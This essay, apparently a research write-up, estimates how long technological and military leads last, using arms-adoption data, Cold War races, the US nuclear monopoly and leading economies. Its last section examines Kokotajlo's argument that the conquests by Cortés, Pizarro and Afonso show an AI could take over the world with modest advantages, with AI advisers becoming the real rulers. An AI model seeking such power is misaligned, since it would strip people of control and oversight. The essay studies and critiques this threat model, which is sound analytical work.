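Hariri and Wingender started with conventional offensive weapons, which ruled out nuclear bombs and missile defenses. They left out naval weapons because landlocked countries have no use for them. They originally collected the data to study how governments repress their own people, so the 2025 list also omits weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles. This left small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, attack helicopters and armed drones.

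Within these categories, they looked for radical changes. A completely new kind of weapon, such as the first tank, qualified easily. An improved version had to be much better by a measurable standard, such as range or rate of fire, and many states had to have adopted it. Prussia's breech-loading rifle qualified because it fired three to five times as fast as muzzle-loading rifles. Soldiers could also reload it lying down.

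Requiring widespread use makes leads look shorter, because it leaves out some of the longest ones. It excludes any improved weapon that only one state ever managed to build, which probably includes the American stealth bomber.

A state counts as an adopter from the first year in which its army, police or other forces have the weapon in regular use, so prototypes don't count. The data don't include quantities, because sources seldom give them before the 20th century. In *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (2023), Hariri and Wingender argue that possession is still informative, since armies prefer standard equipment and replace old weapons quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years. Hariri and Wingender also found that arms spread faster than civilian technology.

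The data come from about 500 sources and are unusually complete. For 95.5% of the combinations of state and weapon, Hariri and Wingender know either the exact year of adoption or that it fell outside the period. For the rest, they have only a range of years. An error of two or three years hardly matters for a state that adopted a weapon 40 years late, but it could hide a short monopoly.

### How soon other states followed

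Hariri and Wingender calculate how many years each state lagged behind the first adopter of a weapon. The leading military powers (Russia, the United States and those in Western Europe) lagged by an average of five to ten years. Even these states were often well behind, because different countries were first with different weapons. Prussia, and later Germany, led for much of the 19th century, and the United States led for most of the 20th.

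An average lag is usually longer than a monopoly, which ends as soon as the quickest follower arrives. Hariri and Wingender don't list monopolies, but the dates they give for individual weapons put limits on several:

| Weapon | First state | Next state with a known date | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet fighter | Germany and Britain, 1944 | – | None |
| Tank | Britain, 1916 | France, 1917 | 1 year |
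| Fast metal-framed fighter | Soviet Union, 1934 | Germany, 1937 | 3 years at most |
| Field gun that absorbs its own recoil | France, 1898 | Germany, 1904 | 6 years at most |
| Stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years at most |
| Breech-loading rifle | Prussia, 1848 | An ally of Prussia, before 1866 | Less than 18 years |

Each gap is the difference between the two years, and the Chinese date comes from the Gillis. Most of the gaps are upper limits because a third state may have adopted the weapon in between. Their median is 4.5 years, so the true median can't be higher. But these are just the weapons whose dates are easy to find, and six cases are too few for a base rate.

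For some weapons no state had a clear lead. Inventors in Belgium and the United States independently developed hand-cranked machine guns in the early 1860s, and rifled field guns appeared in Britain, France and Prussia within a few years of each other. The naval weapons that the data leave out include similar cases. According to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*, France began building the first seagoing ironclad, the *Gloire*, in March 1858. Britain ordered HMS *Warrior* in response in 1859, the year the *Gloire* was launched (Naval Gazing 2017).

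The second state to adopt a weapon is sometimes friendly to the first. A few of Prussia's allies adopted its rifle before any other state did, and the United States sells the F-35 stealth fighter to friendly countries. A purchase counts as an adoption in the data, so a leader can end its own monopoly by selling to a friendly state while keeping its advantage over its enemies.

A weapon can take much longer to reach ten states. Only a few states still lacked breech-loading rifles by 1870, so at least ten had them within 22 years of Prussia first issuing them to its soldiers. But rifles are cheap. Tanks, field guns with recoil absorption and jet fighters had each still not reached some states fifty years after the first one appeared. Hariri and Wingender suggest that small countries often chose to rely on allies or on being remote.

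The list also divides tanks, fighters and attack helicopters into generations, which allows a rough test of whether leaders stay ahead when a weapon is improved. Britain had the first tank, but the Soviet Union was first with the next two generations, the United States with the one after and West Germany with the latest. For ten pairs of consecutive generations across the three kinds of weapon, the paper names the state that was first with each generation. The same state was first with both in only three pairs. The median interval between generations was 12 years.

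The first state to build a new generation of a weapon doesn't necessarily have the best version, and experts could draw the boundaries between generations differently. Still, the pattern resembles the one among companies, where pioneers often lost first place when the technology changed.

### Do better weapons win wars?

Hariri and Wingender gave each state a point for every weapon on the list that it had or had already replaced with something better. They looked at 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. States that started a war with a higher score than their target won 89% of the time, and those with a lower score won 50% of the time, counting a draw as half a win.

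States with better weapons also tend to be larger and richer, which helps in war too. When Hariri and Wingender accounted for material strength, a measure that combines population, industry and military resources, the advantage from better arms fell from 39 percentage points to 29. Their estimates imply the following chances of winning for the state that starts a war:

| | Weaker in resources | Stronger in resources |
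|---|---|---|
| Less advanced arms | 43% | 67% |
| More advanced arms | 72% | 96% |

These are correlations, and Hariri and Wingender leave the question of cause to later work. Governments choose which wars to start, and a government with better weapons may also have better officers. The war records also contain errors. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* found that more than 30% of 95 wars in the Correlates of War list needed a correction to at least one basic entry, such as who started the war or who won. If the errors are random, they probably make the link between arms and victory look weaker than it is.

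The result also covers states that were ahead by any amount, even by a single weapon that many others had, so it gives little evidence about the value of a monopoly. Leads could change during a war. States that adopted more new weapons than their target during the fighting were about 26 percentage points more likely to win, after accounting for the arms they started with.

### Cold War races

Nuclear bombs and space rockets are missing from the Arms Technology Data, but the United States and the Soviet Union raced harder for them than for almost anything else. Bostrom tabulates several such races in *Superintelligence* to judge how far ahead of its rivals a leading project might be. The gaps in four of them, dated by the first successful test or flight, are as follows:

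| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |

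The median lead is 12 months, but it depends on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage design like the American one on 22 November 1955, and using that date would make the gap 37 months and the median 26. But the American device of 1952 was as big as a small building and no plane could have carried it, while the 1953 Soviet device was small enough for a bomber.

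Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on the milestone used. The Soviet Union was the first to fly one over its full range, but the United States declared its Atlas missile operational in September 1959, four months before the Soviet military formally accepted its own.

All four gaps come from a single rivalry, within a period of less than 14 years. Each government was already working on most of these technologies when the other succeeded, and both were willing to spend almost any amount. The table is good evidence of how quickly one determined superpower can match another, but much weaker evidence about leads over weaker or less interested states.

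The first states to build nuclear bombs and launch satellites led some others by more than half a century. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India had all tested nuclear bombs by 1974. Israel and South Africa built bombs without announcing them, and Pakistan tested its own in 1998. North Korea became the tenth state to build one when it tested a bomb in 2006, 61 years after the United States. Leaving out the countries that inherited Soviet rockets, it was also the tenth to put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket, in 2012, 55 years after the Soviet Union.

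### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, one month and 13 days, but it did not come to dominate the world. People still disagree about whether it could have. Part of the answer is that it had few bombs, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

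| Year | Bombs | Total yield (kilotons of TNT) | Average per bomb (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 25 |

The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an environmental group, gives higher numbers than the official count, including 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The official figures are probably more accurate because the department had the records, and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers to the 1993 release for the early years. By both counts, more than half the bombs in the 1949 stockpile were less than about a year old.

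Delivering the bombs would have been hard. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). B-29s were slower than the new jet fighters, and many would have had to cross long stretches of defended territory.

Even if every bomb had reached its target, the damage might not have defeated the Soviet Union. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield raised to the power of 2/3, so a 25-kiloton bomb destroys about as much area as 855 separate one-ton explosions (25,000^(2/3) ≈ 855). By this rule, the 50 bombs of 1948 were equivalent to about 43,000 one-ton explosions, and the 170 of 1949 to about 145,000. The Western Allies dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe during the Second World War. The comparison is crude because it leaves out fire, radiation and the shock of losing dozens of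 cities within days.

A country can sometimes get its way by threatening damage short of defeat, but its nuclear monopoly doesn't seem to have given the United States much of this power over the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet government rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The bomb may have deterred bolder moves, such as an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have made them.

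Another explanation is that the United States never tried to dominate. Most American soldiers had gone home, the public was tired of war, and only a small minority called for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. This explanation overlaps with the first one, because the number of bombs was partly a choice. The country built only seven in 1946 and four in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Technical problems and the loss of wartime staff slowed the early work, but a government that planned to use its monopoly would presumably have made bombs a higher priority.

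A US monopoly lasting until 1953 would have been a much stronger test of whether being alone with the bomb is decisive. Before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most likely date. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 warheads, with 17 times the total yield of its 1949 arsenal.

Recording only when each state acquired nuclear weapons also leaves out how many it had. A data set like Hariri and Wingender's would list the United States as a nuclear power from 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1949. It would not show that the United States had only a handful of bombs for some years of its monopoly, or that it later had a large lead in numbers. Norris argues that the Soviet Union also eventually matched each later American advance, including smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and that the United States could never take advantage of its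 superiority.

### Ten revolutions in six centuries

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, studies only the changes that transformed warfare, and counts as many as ten of these "military revolutions" since the 14th century. In the first, English archers and Swiss pikemen ended the dominance of armored cavalry. The latest is the nuclear bomb. He defines a revolution as a combination of new technology with new methods and organizations, which often makes forces at least ten times as effective.

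Krepinevich, a former US Army officer who worked on military strategy at the Pentagon, concludes that the advantages from these military revolutions have become "increasingly short-lived". France did not exploit the infantry revolution until late in the 15th century, more than a hundred years after English archers helped defeat its army at Crécy in 1346. Europe's other powers needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's army. Germany partly offset Britain's advantage from the *Dreadnought* within four years. Krepinevich finds that no country has held a prolonged monopoly during a military revolution in the last two centuries.

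The long English lead accounts for much of the difference, and its length depends on how one measures it. France invested in cannon instead of copying the English system, and by 1442 it was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. It won the Hundred Years' War in 1453. If a lead ends when a rival finds something better, England's was shorter than the French delay suggests.

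The trend since Krepinevich wrote is less clear. His later book, *The Origins of Victory*, covers the precision-guided weapons that the United States used against Iraq in 1991. Overy (2024), reviewing the book in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, judges that the American lead is now "slender at best" because China and Russia have caught up. By Overy's account, the lead lasted about 30 years, longer than any of Krepinevich's examples since Napoleon.

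A short military lead can still be decisive. Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940, though Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a study he wrote for the Pentagon in 1992, dates its dominance on land only from 1939 to 1942. But the British and French had about as many tanks as Germany, of similar quality, as well as modern aircraft and radios. Germany's advantage came from how it used this equipment, not from better technology.

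Krepinevich chose cases that changed warfare, so his list of revolutions also leaves out new weapons that made little difference. It therefore can't show how often a new weapon gives its owner a large advantage. Deciding which changes count as revolutions is also a matter of judgement. His 1992 study found about four since 1800, and the 1994 essay lists roughly five. The historian Williamson Murray prefers four great "military-social revolutions", one of them the French Revolution, with smaller military changes within each.

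### Leads that nobody challenged

Prussia's breech-loading rifle has the longest possible lead in the table of conventional weapons, though it wasn't especially hard to copy. Most other armies didn't think it was worth having until Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 almost every state had breech-loading rifles. Prussia's lead therefore lasted about 18 years if we count from when its soldiers were first issued the rifle, but only about four if we count from the 1866 war that convinced its rivals.

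Britain was also slow to modernize its warships in the 19th century, because it already had the strongest fleet and little reason to make it obsolete. Once France began to build steam-powered and armored ships, Britain matched it quickly and then took the lead. In such cases, as with the Moon landings, rivals were content to wait, so the delay doesn't show how long they needed to copy the technology.

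Hariri and Wingender's statistics support this. Among countries that eventually adopted a weapon, those that fought a war within ten years of its invention adopted it about 2.5 years sooner, and those with a neighbor that adopted it in that period were about 3.2 years sooner. These estimates compare each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences in wealth or industry don't explain them. A war or a newly armed neighbor gives a government a reason to hurry, though it doesn't make the weapon easier to build.

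Some weapons attract no rivals because they aren't very useful. The American Davy Crockett was a jeep-portable launcher that fired a tiny nuclear warhead between 600 and 4,000 meters. Norris repeats a claim that the deadly radius of the explosion was larger than the weapon's range. No other army is known to have fielded one, so a simple count would give the United States a lead that began around 1961 and never ended. Hariri and Wingender's rule about widespread use removes most such weapons, but it also removes those that rivals wanted and couldn't build.

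A better count would record when each rival started trying to build the weapon. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and took four years, with the help of stolen American designs. doc.surf's *Nuclear weapons of the United States* dates the American program from October 1939, which means it took nearly six years. China worked on a stealth fighter for twenty years, about five times as long as the Soviet effort. If we compare only the dates of adoption, China appears to have taken just three times as long as the Soviet Union to catch up.

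## How long do whole nations stay at the technological front?

A country can lose each of its leads within a few years and still stay ahead for generations if it keeps producing new ones faster than its rivals do. Suppose one country makes 40 important inventions a year, its nearest rival makes 10, and each copies the other's inventions after three years. At any moment, the first country has 120 inventions that the rival hasn't yet copied, and the rival has 30 that the first country hasn't.

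The historian of technology Donald Cardwell wrote in 1972 that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period," and added that some other nation had always taken over. Scholars call this claim Cardwell's law. Milner and Solstad (2021) quote the passage in *Technological Change and the International System*.

### Why a creative nation might stop

In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), the economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the law to political resistance to new technology. He argues that almost every new technique makes somebody's skills or equipment less valuable. The losers can rarely win in the market, so they turn to guild rules, safety regulations, tariffs, strikes or arson. They often have an advantage in politics because each of them loses a lot, while the benefits are spread thinly over many consumers.

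Innovators can come to oppose innovation, as printers did. Guilds of scribes fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. Printers then formed guilds of their own, which kept printing technology almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

Opponents of a technique also try to move the decision about it from the market to a parliament, a court or a panel of experts. They do this because, as Mokyr (1997) points out in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, people can vote for a product by buying it, but refusing to buy it doesn't stop anyone else from doing so.

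Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated this struggle and found that, under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in permanent stagnation. A simpler calculation shows why. If an economy has a 20% chance of getting stuck in each generation and can never get out, its chance of still being creative after *n* generations is 0.8ⁿ, which is 41% after four generations and about 1% after 20.

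In Mokyr's simulation, a world of several competing economies can stay creative even if each economy alone would not. Having more economies isn't enough to explain this, because with ten isolated economies in the simpler calculation, the chance that even one is still creative after 20 generations is only 11%. Competition must also have some other effect, such as frightening a government into overruling the groups that block new methods.

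Mokyr thinks Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution was that its government consistently sided with innovators against those who resisted new machines. In 1809, Parliament repealed a 1551 law that banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth. In France, organized papermakers used sabotage and arson to hold back a machine that pulped rags. But Mokyr concedes that the difference between the two countries is hard to measure, and resistance sometimes failed. British handloom weavers rioted in the 1820s but did not slow the power loom.

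These cases show that groups threatened by a technique can delay it. Such resistance would explain Cardwell's law only if these groups also grew stronger the longer a country stayed creative. The printers of Basel fit that pattern, but one trade is weak evidence about whole nations.

### Nine leaders in a thousand years

The usual list of leading economies is the Netherlands, then Britain, then the United States. The political scientists Modelski and Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), start much earlier, in tenth-century China. They date leads by "leading sectors", the new industries or trades that most change the world economy in their time. Each sector starts slowly and then grows fast, over a period of roughly 50 to 60 years known as a Kondratieff wave, and the leader is the country where the wave begins.

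Thompson, in *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, reprints their dates and adds his view of which leaders were ahead in technology and not only in trade or shipping. Measured from the start of a leader's first wave to the end of its last, the leads are:

| Leader | Main sectors | Dates | Years | Ahead in technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Song China | Printing, rice, iron | 930–1060 | 130 | Yes |
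| Southern Song China | Public finance, sea trade | 1060–1190 | 130 | Yes |
| Genoa | Trade fairs, Black Sea trade | 1190–1300 | 110 | Only in shipping |
| Venice | Galley fleets, pepper | 1300–1430 | 130 | Mainly in shipping |
| Portugal | African gold, Indian pepper | 1430–1540 | 110 | Only in shipping |
| Netherlands | Baltic, Atlantic and Asian trade | 1540–1640 | 100 | Yes |
| Britain, first lead | American and Asian trade | 1640–1740 | 100 | No |
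| Britain, second lead | Cotton, iron, steam, railways | 1740–1850 | 110 | Yes |
| United States | Steel, electricity, cars, computers | 1850– | Unfinished | Yes |

The eight finished leads all lasted between 100 and 130 years, which is suspiciously regular. Modelski and Thompson assign each finished leader two waves of 50 to 60 years, or 100 to 120 years in total. Britain had four waves, so it appears as two leaders. Counted once, it led for 210 years. Thompson lists a third wave for the United States, but Modelski's *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System* leaves the leader for that period blank.

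The dates of the economic waves also match the dates of wars. The theory says that a global war tends to fall between a leader's two waves, and Thompson gives the same years for four global wars and for the slow first phases of four new economic waves (1580–1609, 1688–1713, 1792–1815 and 1914–1945). If the researchers used wars to date the waves, the dates can't be evidence that wars and waves go together. Modelski calls the dates approximate.

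Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave*, tested the related claim that dominance at sea rises and falls about every 110 years. He used Modelski and Thompson's own figures on warships since 1494 to calculate how concentrated naval power was each year, squaring each country's share and adding the results. This index is 1 if one navy has every ship and 0.25 if four navies are equal. He then ran a frequency analysis of the index, which would reveal a regular cycle, and found none.

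Silverberg also explains why researchers keep finding cycles. In data that drift slowly, the strongest apparent cycle is half as long as the record, so researchers with a century of economic statistics will tend to find a 50-year wave. He did find that naval concentration was very persistent, so dominance can last a long time without having a standard length. But the dates of dominance depended heavily on how much concentration he required to call a country dominant.

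### How well does Cardwell's law hold up?

Most scholars use a much shorter list. According to Thompson, the United States has the strongest claim to have been a world leader, followed by Britain, and most schools of thought leave out even the Netherlands. That leaves two or three cases, one of which is still ongoing.

Among the technological leads since 1500 in the table, the Netherlands led for 100 years, Britain for 110, and the United States for 176 so far, if it still leads. The Kaplan–Meier median is 110 years. With so few cases, treating Britain as one leader from 1640 nearly doubles the median, to 210 years. If we instead keep Britain's two leads separate and date each lead from its first period of fast growth, the median falls to 87 years.

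The sequence is also a poor test of Cardwell's law because a country can lose first place without becoming less creative, if others become more inventive. On these dates Britain's lead ended in 1850, but Britain later built the first tanks and the first aircraft carrier. Cardwell also didn't say how long "historically short" is. If a century counts as short, the Dutch and British cases fit, and the American lead may not have ended yet.

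### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the focus on leading sectors is a mistake, and that what matters most is how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Spreading one through the whole economy makes a country more productive everywhere, while dominating a single new industry brings gains mainly in that industry.

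Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, summarize his evidence from three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain spread machinery and factory methods across many industries. It had a large class of trained mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures.
- In the second, in the late 19th century, Germany had the star chemists. The United States became the economic leader by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts.
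- In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

The British case does little to help us choose between the two theories, because Britain also led in the new industries of the time. Germany and Japan are better tests. A theory based on leading sectors would have predicted that Japan would overtake the United States, but it didn't.

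One reviewer, David Kang, objects that Japan was too small. He puts its population at about a third of America's, though Ding's figure of about half is closer. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. These two figures must have been measured differently, since 85% of America's output per person with half its population gives a total of about 43%. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen.

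Kang therefore seems right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy. But Ding's theory is mostly about productivity, and Japan's productivity had come close enough that its failure to catch up needs explaining. The slow spread of computers is one explanation. Kang offers another, an unwillingness to reform the economy, and notes that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019.

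Daniel Drezner also objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding claims to explain only part of the rise of great powers. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said he was asking the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

If Ding is right, being first matters less than it seems, because a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity. Suppose one country starts using a technology today and spreads it through its economy at a steady rate over 40 years. A rival starts three years later but takes only 25 years to do the same. The rival catches up at the end of year 8, when the technology has reached a fifth of each economy, and is ahead after that.

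### When countries hurry to catch up

How quickly followers adopt a technology may also depend on how power is distributed in the world. Milner and Solstad tracked the use of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 170 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the concentration of power in each year as

√((Σ*s*ᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*))

where *n* is the number of countries and *s*ᵢ is country *i*'s share of the world's resources, averaged over population, urban population, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending. The measure is 0 if all countries are equal and 1 if one country has everything.

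When the concentration of power among states was one standard deviation below average, the use of a new technology per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.3%. At the higher rate, use grows tenfold in about 41 years instead of 54. Milner and Solstad's explanation, which is close to Mokyr's, is that a government with several strong rivals has more to fear from falling behind, so it is more willing to overrule industries that want to keep a new technology out.

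Their example is Sweden, whose parliament had rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the government soon decided to build the main lines itself. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The war probably mattered more here than the general balance of power. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by their estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year.

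Milner and Solstad also found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. This makes it less likely that adoption was driving concentration, though something else could have affected both. The evidence is also thinner than its 80,000 observations suggest, because all countries share one concentration figure each year. That leaves only 188 years to compare, and neighboring years are much alike.

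For these 20 technologies, they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention. Their result supports Mokyr's view that rivalry weakens resistance to new methods, but not the idea that it produces more inventions. It also means that a lag measured when one or two countries dominated the world may overstate the lag in a period with many strong rivals.

### An invention, a field or an economy

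Estimates of how long leads last differ enormously depending on what is doing the leading:

| Unit | What the study timed | Result | Cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invention | Years until a competitor entered, for products of 1967–1986 | 3.4 (mean) | 5 | Agarwal and Gort |
| A field | Years until the pioneer lost first place in a postwar market | 5 (median) | 16 | Golder and Tellis |
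| An economy | Years as technological leader since 1500 | 110 (median) | 3, one unfinished | Dates from Thompson |

The long leads in the last row can't just come from repeated wins in one field. Among tanks, fighters and attack helicopters, a new generation came about every 12 years, and in only three out of ten pairs of consecutive generations was the same state first with both. At that rate, the chance that the first leader would also be first with the next eight generations, and so lead for more than a century, is about 1 in 15,000. National leaders stay ahead because they compete in many fields at once and can lose some while winning others.

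A base rate for leads therefore means little unless the writer names the unit. The first row applies to claims that rivals will soon copy a particular invention. The second applies to forecasts of who will be ahead in a whole field ten years from now, and the third to forecasts of which country will be the leading economy, for which there are almost no historical cases.

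## What do the conquistadors show about decisive leads?

People in the AI debate often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century as evidence of what the holder of a lead can do with it. In these conquests, small forces took control of places with far larger populations. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology, strategy and diplomacy were enough for the conquerors. He concludes that an AI might take over the world without being vastly more powerful than everyone else.

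### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the city, where Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, but Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, and took the city that August.

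Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. The empire had perhaps 10 million people. Two sons of the previous emperor had been fighting for the throne for four years, and their war ended only a month or two after Pizarro arrived, according to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas*. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet the Spaniards. Pizarro ambushed his retinue, captured him, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some of the Inca generals helped Pizarro take the capital, Cusco. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the city. The Spaniards didn't gain complete control until 1572.

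Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the main ports there and shut everyone else out of the trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca, a trading city with perhaps 20,000 defenders, in 1511. His opponents also had guns, and in several battles they had more than he did.

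Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success when he writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513. That year Afonso failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) points out that Muslim merchants from Kerala, in southwestern India, also kept trading with the Red Sea despite all Portuguese attempts to stop them.

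### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the reason the conquistadors succeeded. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but their warriors could still kill a man in armor, and the Spaniards had little gunpowder. The Portuguese had better ships, armor and cannons than their opponents, though not dramatically better. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left.

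He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents hadn't. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for generations.

He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region despite four handicaps:

- It has a tiny share of the world's resources.
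- Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
- It knows very little about the region at first.
- Its members are fighting each other. Pizarro's men, for example, fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest.

Applied to AI, this means a takeover wouldn't require exotic weapons. Better software for drones, missile defense, hacking and propaganda might be enough. Kokotajlo suggests that a war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers of the winning side. He later said he was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

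He also anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. History has had many great conquerors, and any one of them might have been lucky or unusually talented, but he argues that three from the same small region and period, each conquering a different empire, can't be a coincidence. He adds that these weren't a few successes among many failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other target comparable to the Indian Ocean.

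Kokotajlo hadn't heard of Afonso when he started writing. He predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and then found Afonso. That is some evidence of a pattern, but he was looking for another success. To learn how often such ventures worked, he would also have had to look for failures.

### Was the technological gap small?

The gap in the Americas was probably larger than Kokotajlo suggests. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe the contest there as deeply unequal, because the defenders had wooden clubs and obsidian knives and had never faced steel weapons, handguns or efficient cannon. Armies in Europe and Asia had used much of the Spaniards' most useful equipment, including horses, pikes and metal blades, since ancient times, so a Roman legion in the Americas would have had many of the same advantages. Measured by the age of that equipment, the Spaniards were thousands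 of years ahead, compared with 20 to 30 years for the coalition in the Gulf War.

However, Subrahmanyam and Parker support part of Kokotajlo's claim. They write that even a slight military advantage, such as cavalry or better cohesion in small units, was decisive against societies that had been technologically isolated. The disagreement is partly about what "slight" means, since a few dozen horsemen were a small advantage by the standards of European wars but a new kind of weapon to people who had never seen a horse.

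The equipment didn't make the Spaniards unbeatable. According to HistoryNet, a small party from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, fought back against Cortés's horsemen, wounding two men and three horses and killing two other horses. Tlaxcala later became his most important ally. If its leaders had kept fighting instead, his expedition might well have ended there.

### How much did disease matter?

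The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that he had underrated disease. Smallpox came to Mexico with Narváez's force in 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan within five months, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The disease killed 5 to 8 million of Mexico's roughly 25 million people in half a year. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes a further 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, long after Cortés had won.

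In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and the son he had chosen to succeed him, and their deaths led to the civil war. Estimates of the total deaths vary enormously. Lakeman gives about 200,000, or 2% of the population, while others have claimed that most of the population died. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* puts the population at about 10 million in 1532 and reports a count of 8.3 million around 1550, a fall of 17%. If those figures are roughly right, Peru was still well populated when Pizarro arrived, and the epidemic helped him mainly by dividing its rulers.

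Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, that the disease also struck his allies, and that Afonso won without help from disease. He also argued that even enormous losses wouldn't change his conclusion, because a population that outnumbered the invaders 10,000 to one would still outnumber them 1,000 to one if disease killed 90% of it. A critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or carry them out. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading several histories.

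His point about timing is convincing for Mexico, where disease seems to have weakened both sides in a war already under way, but less so for Peru. Without smallpox, Pizarro would probably have faced Huayna Capac and a united empire. Afonso's victories show that Europeans could take ports without an epidemic, but not that a few hundred men could have conquered an empire without one.

Mass death alone doesn't explain the conquests either. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people in the 14th century, and no small band of foreigners took over a kingdom there. But the plague also struck Europe's neighbors, so no healthy outsider was nearby to take advantage.

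### Who did the fighting?

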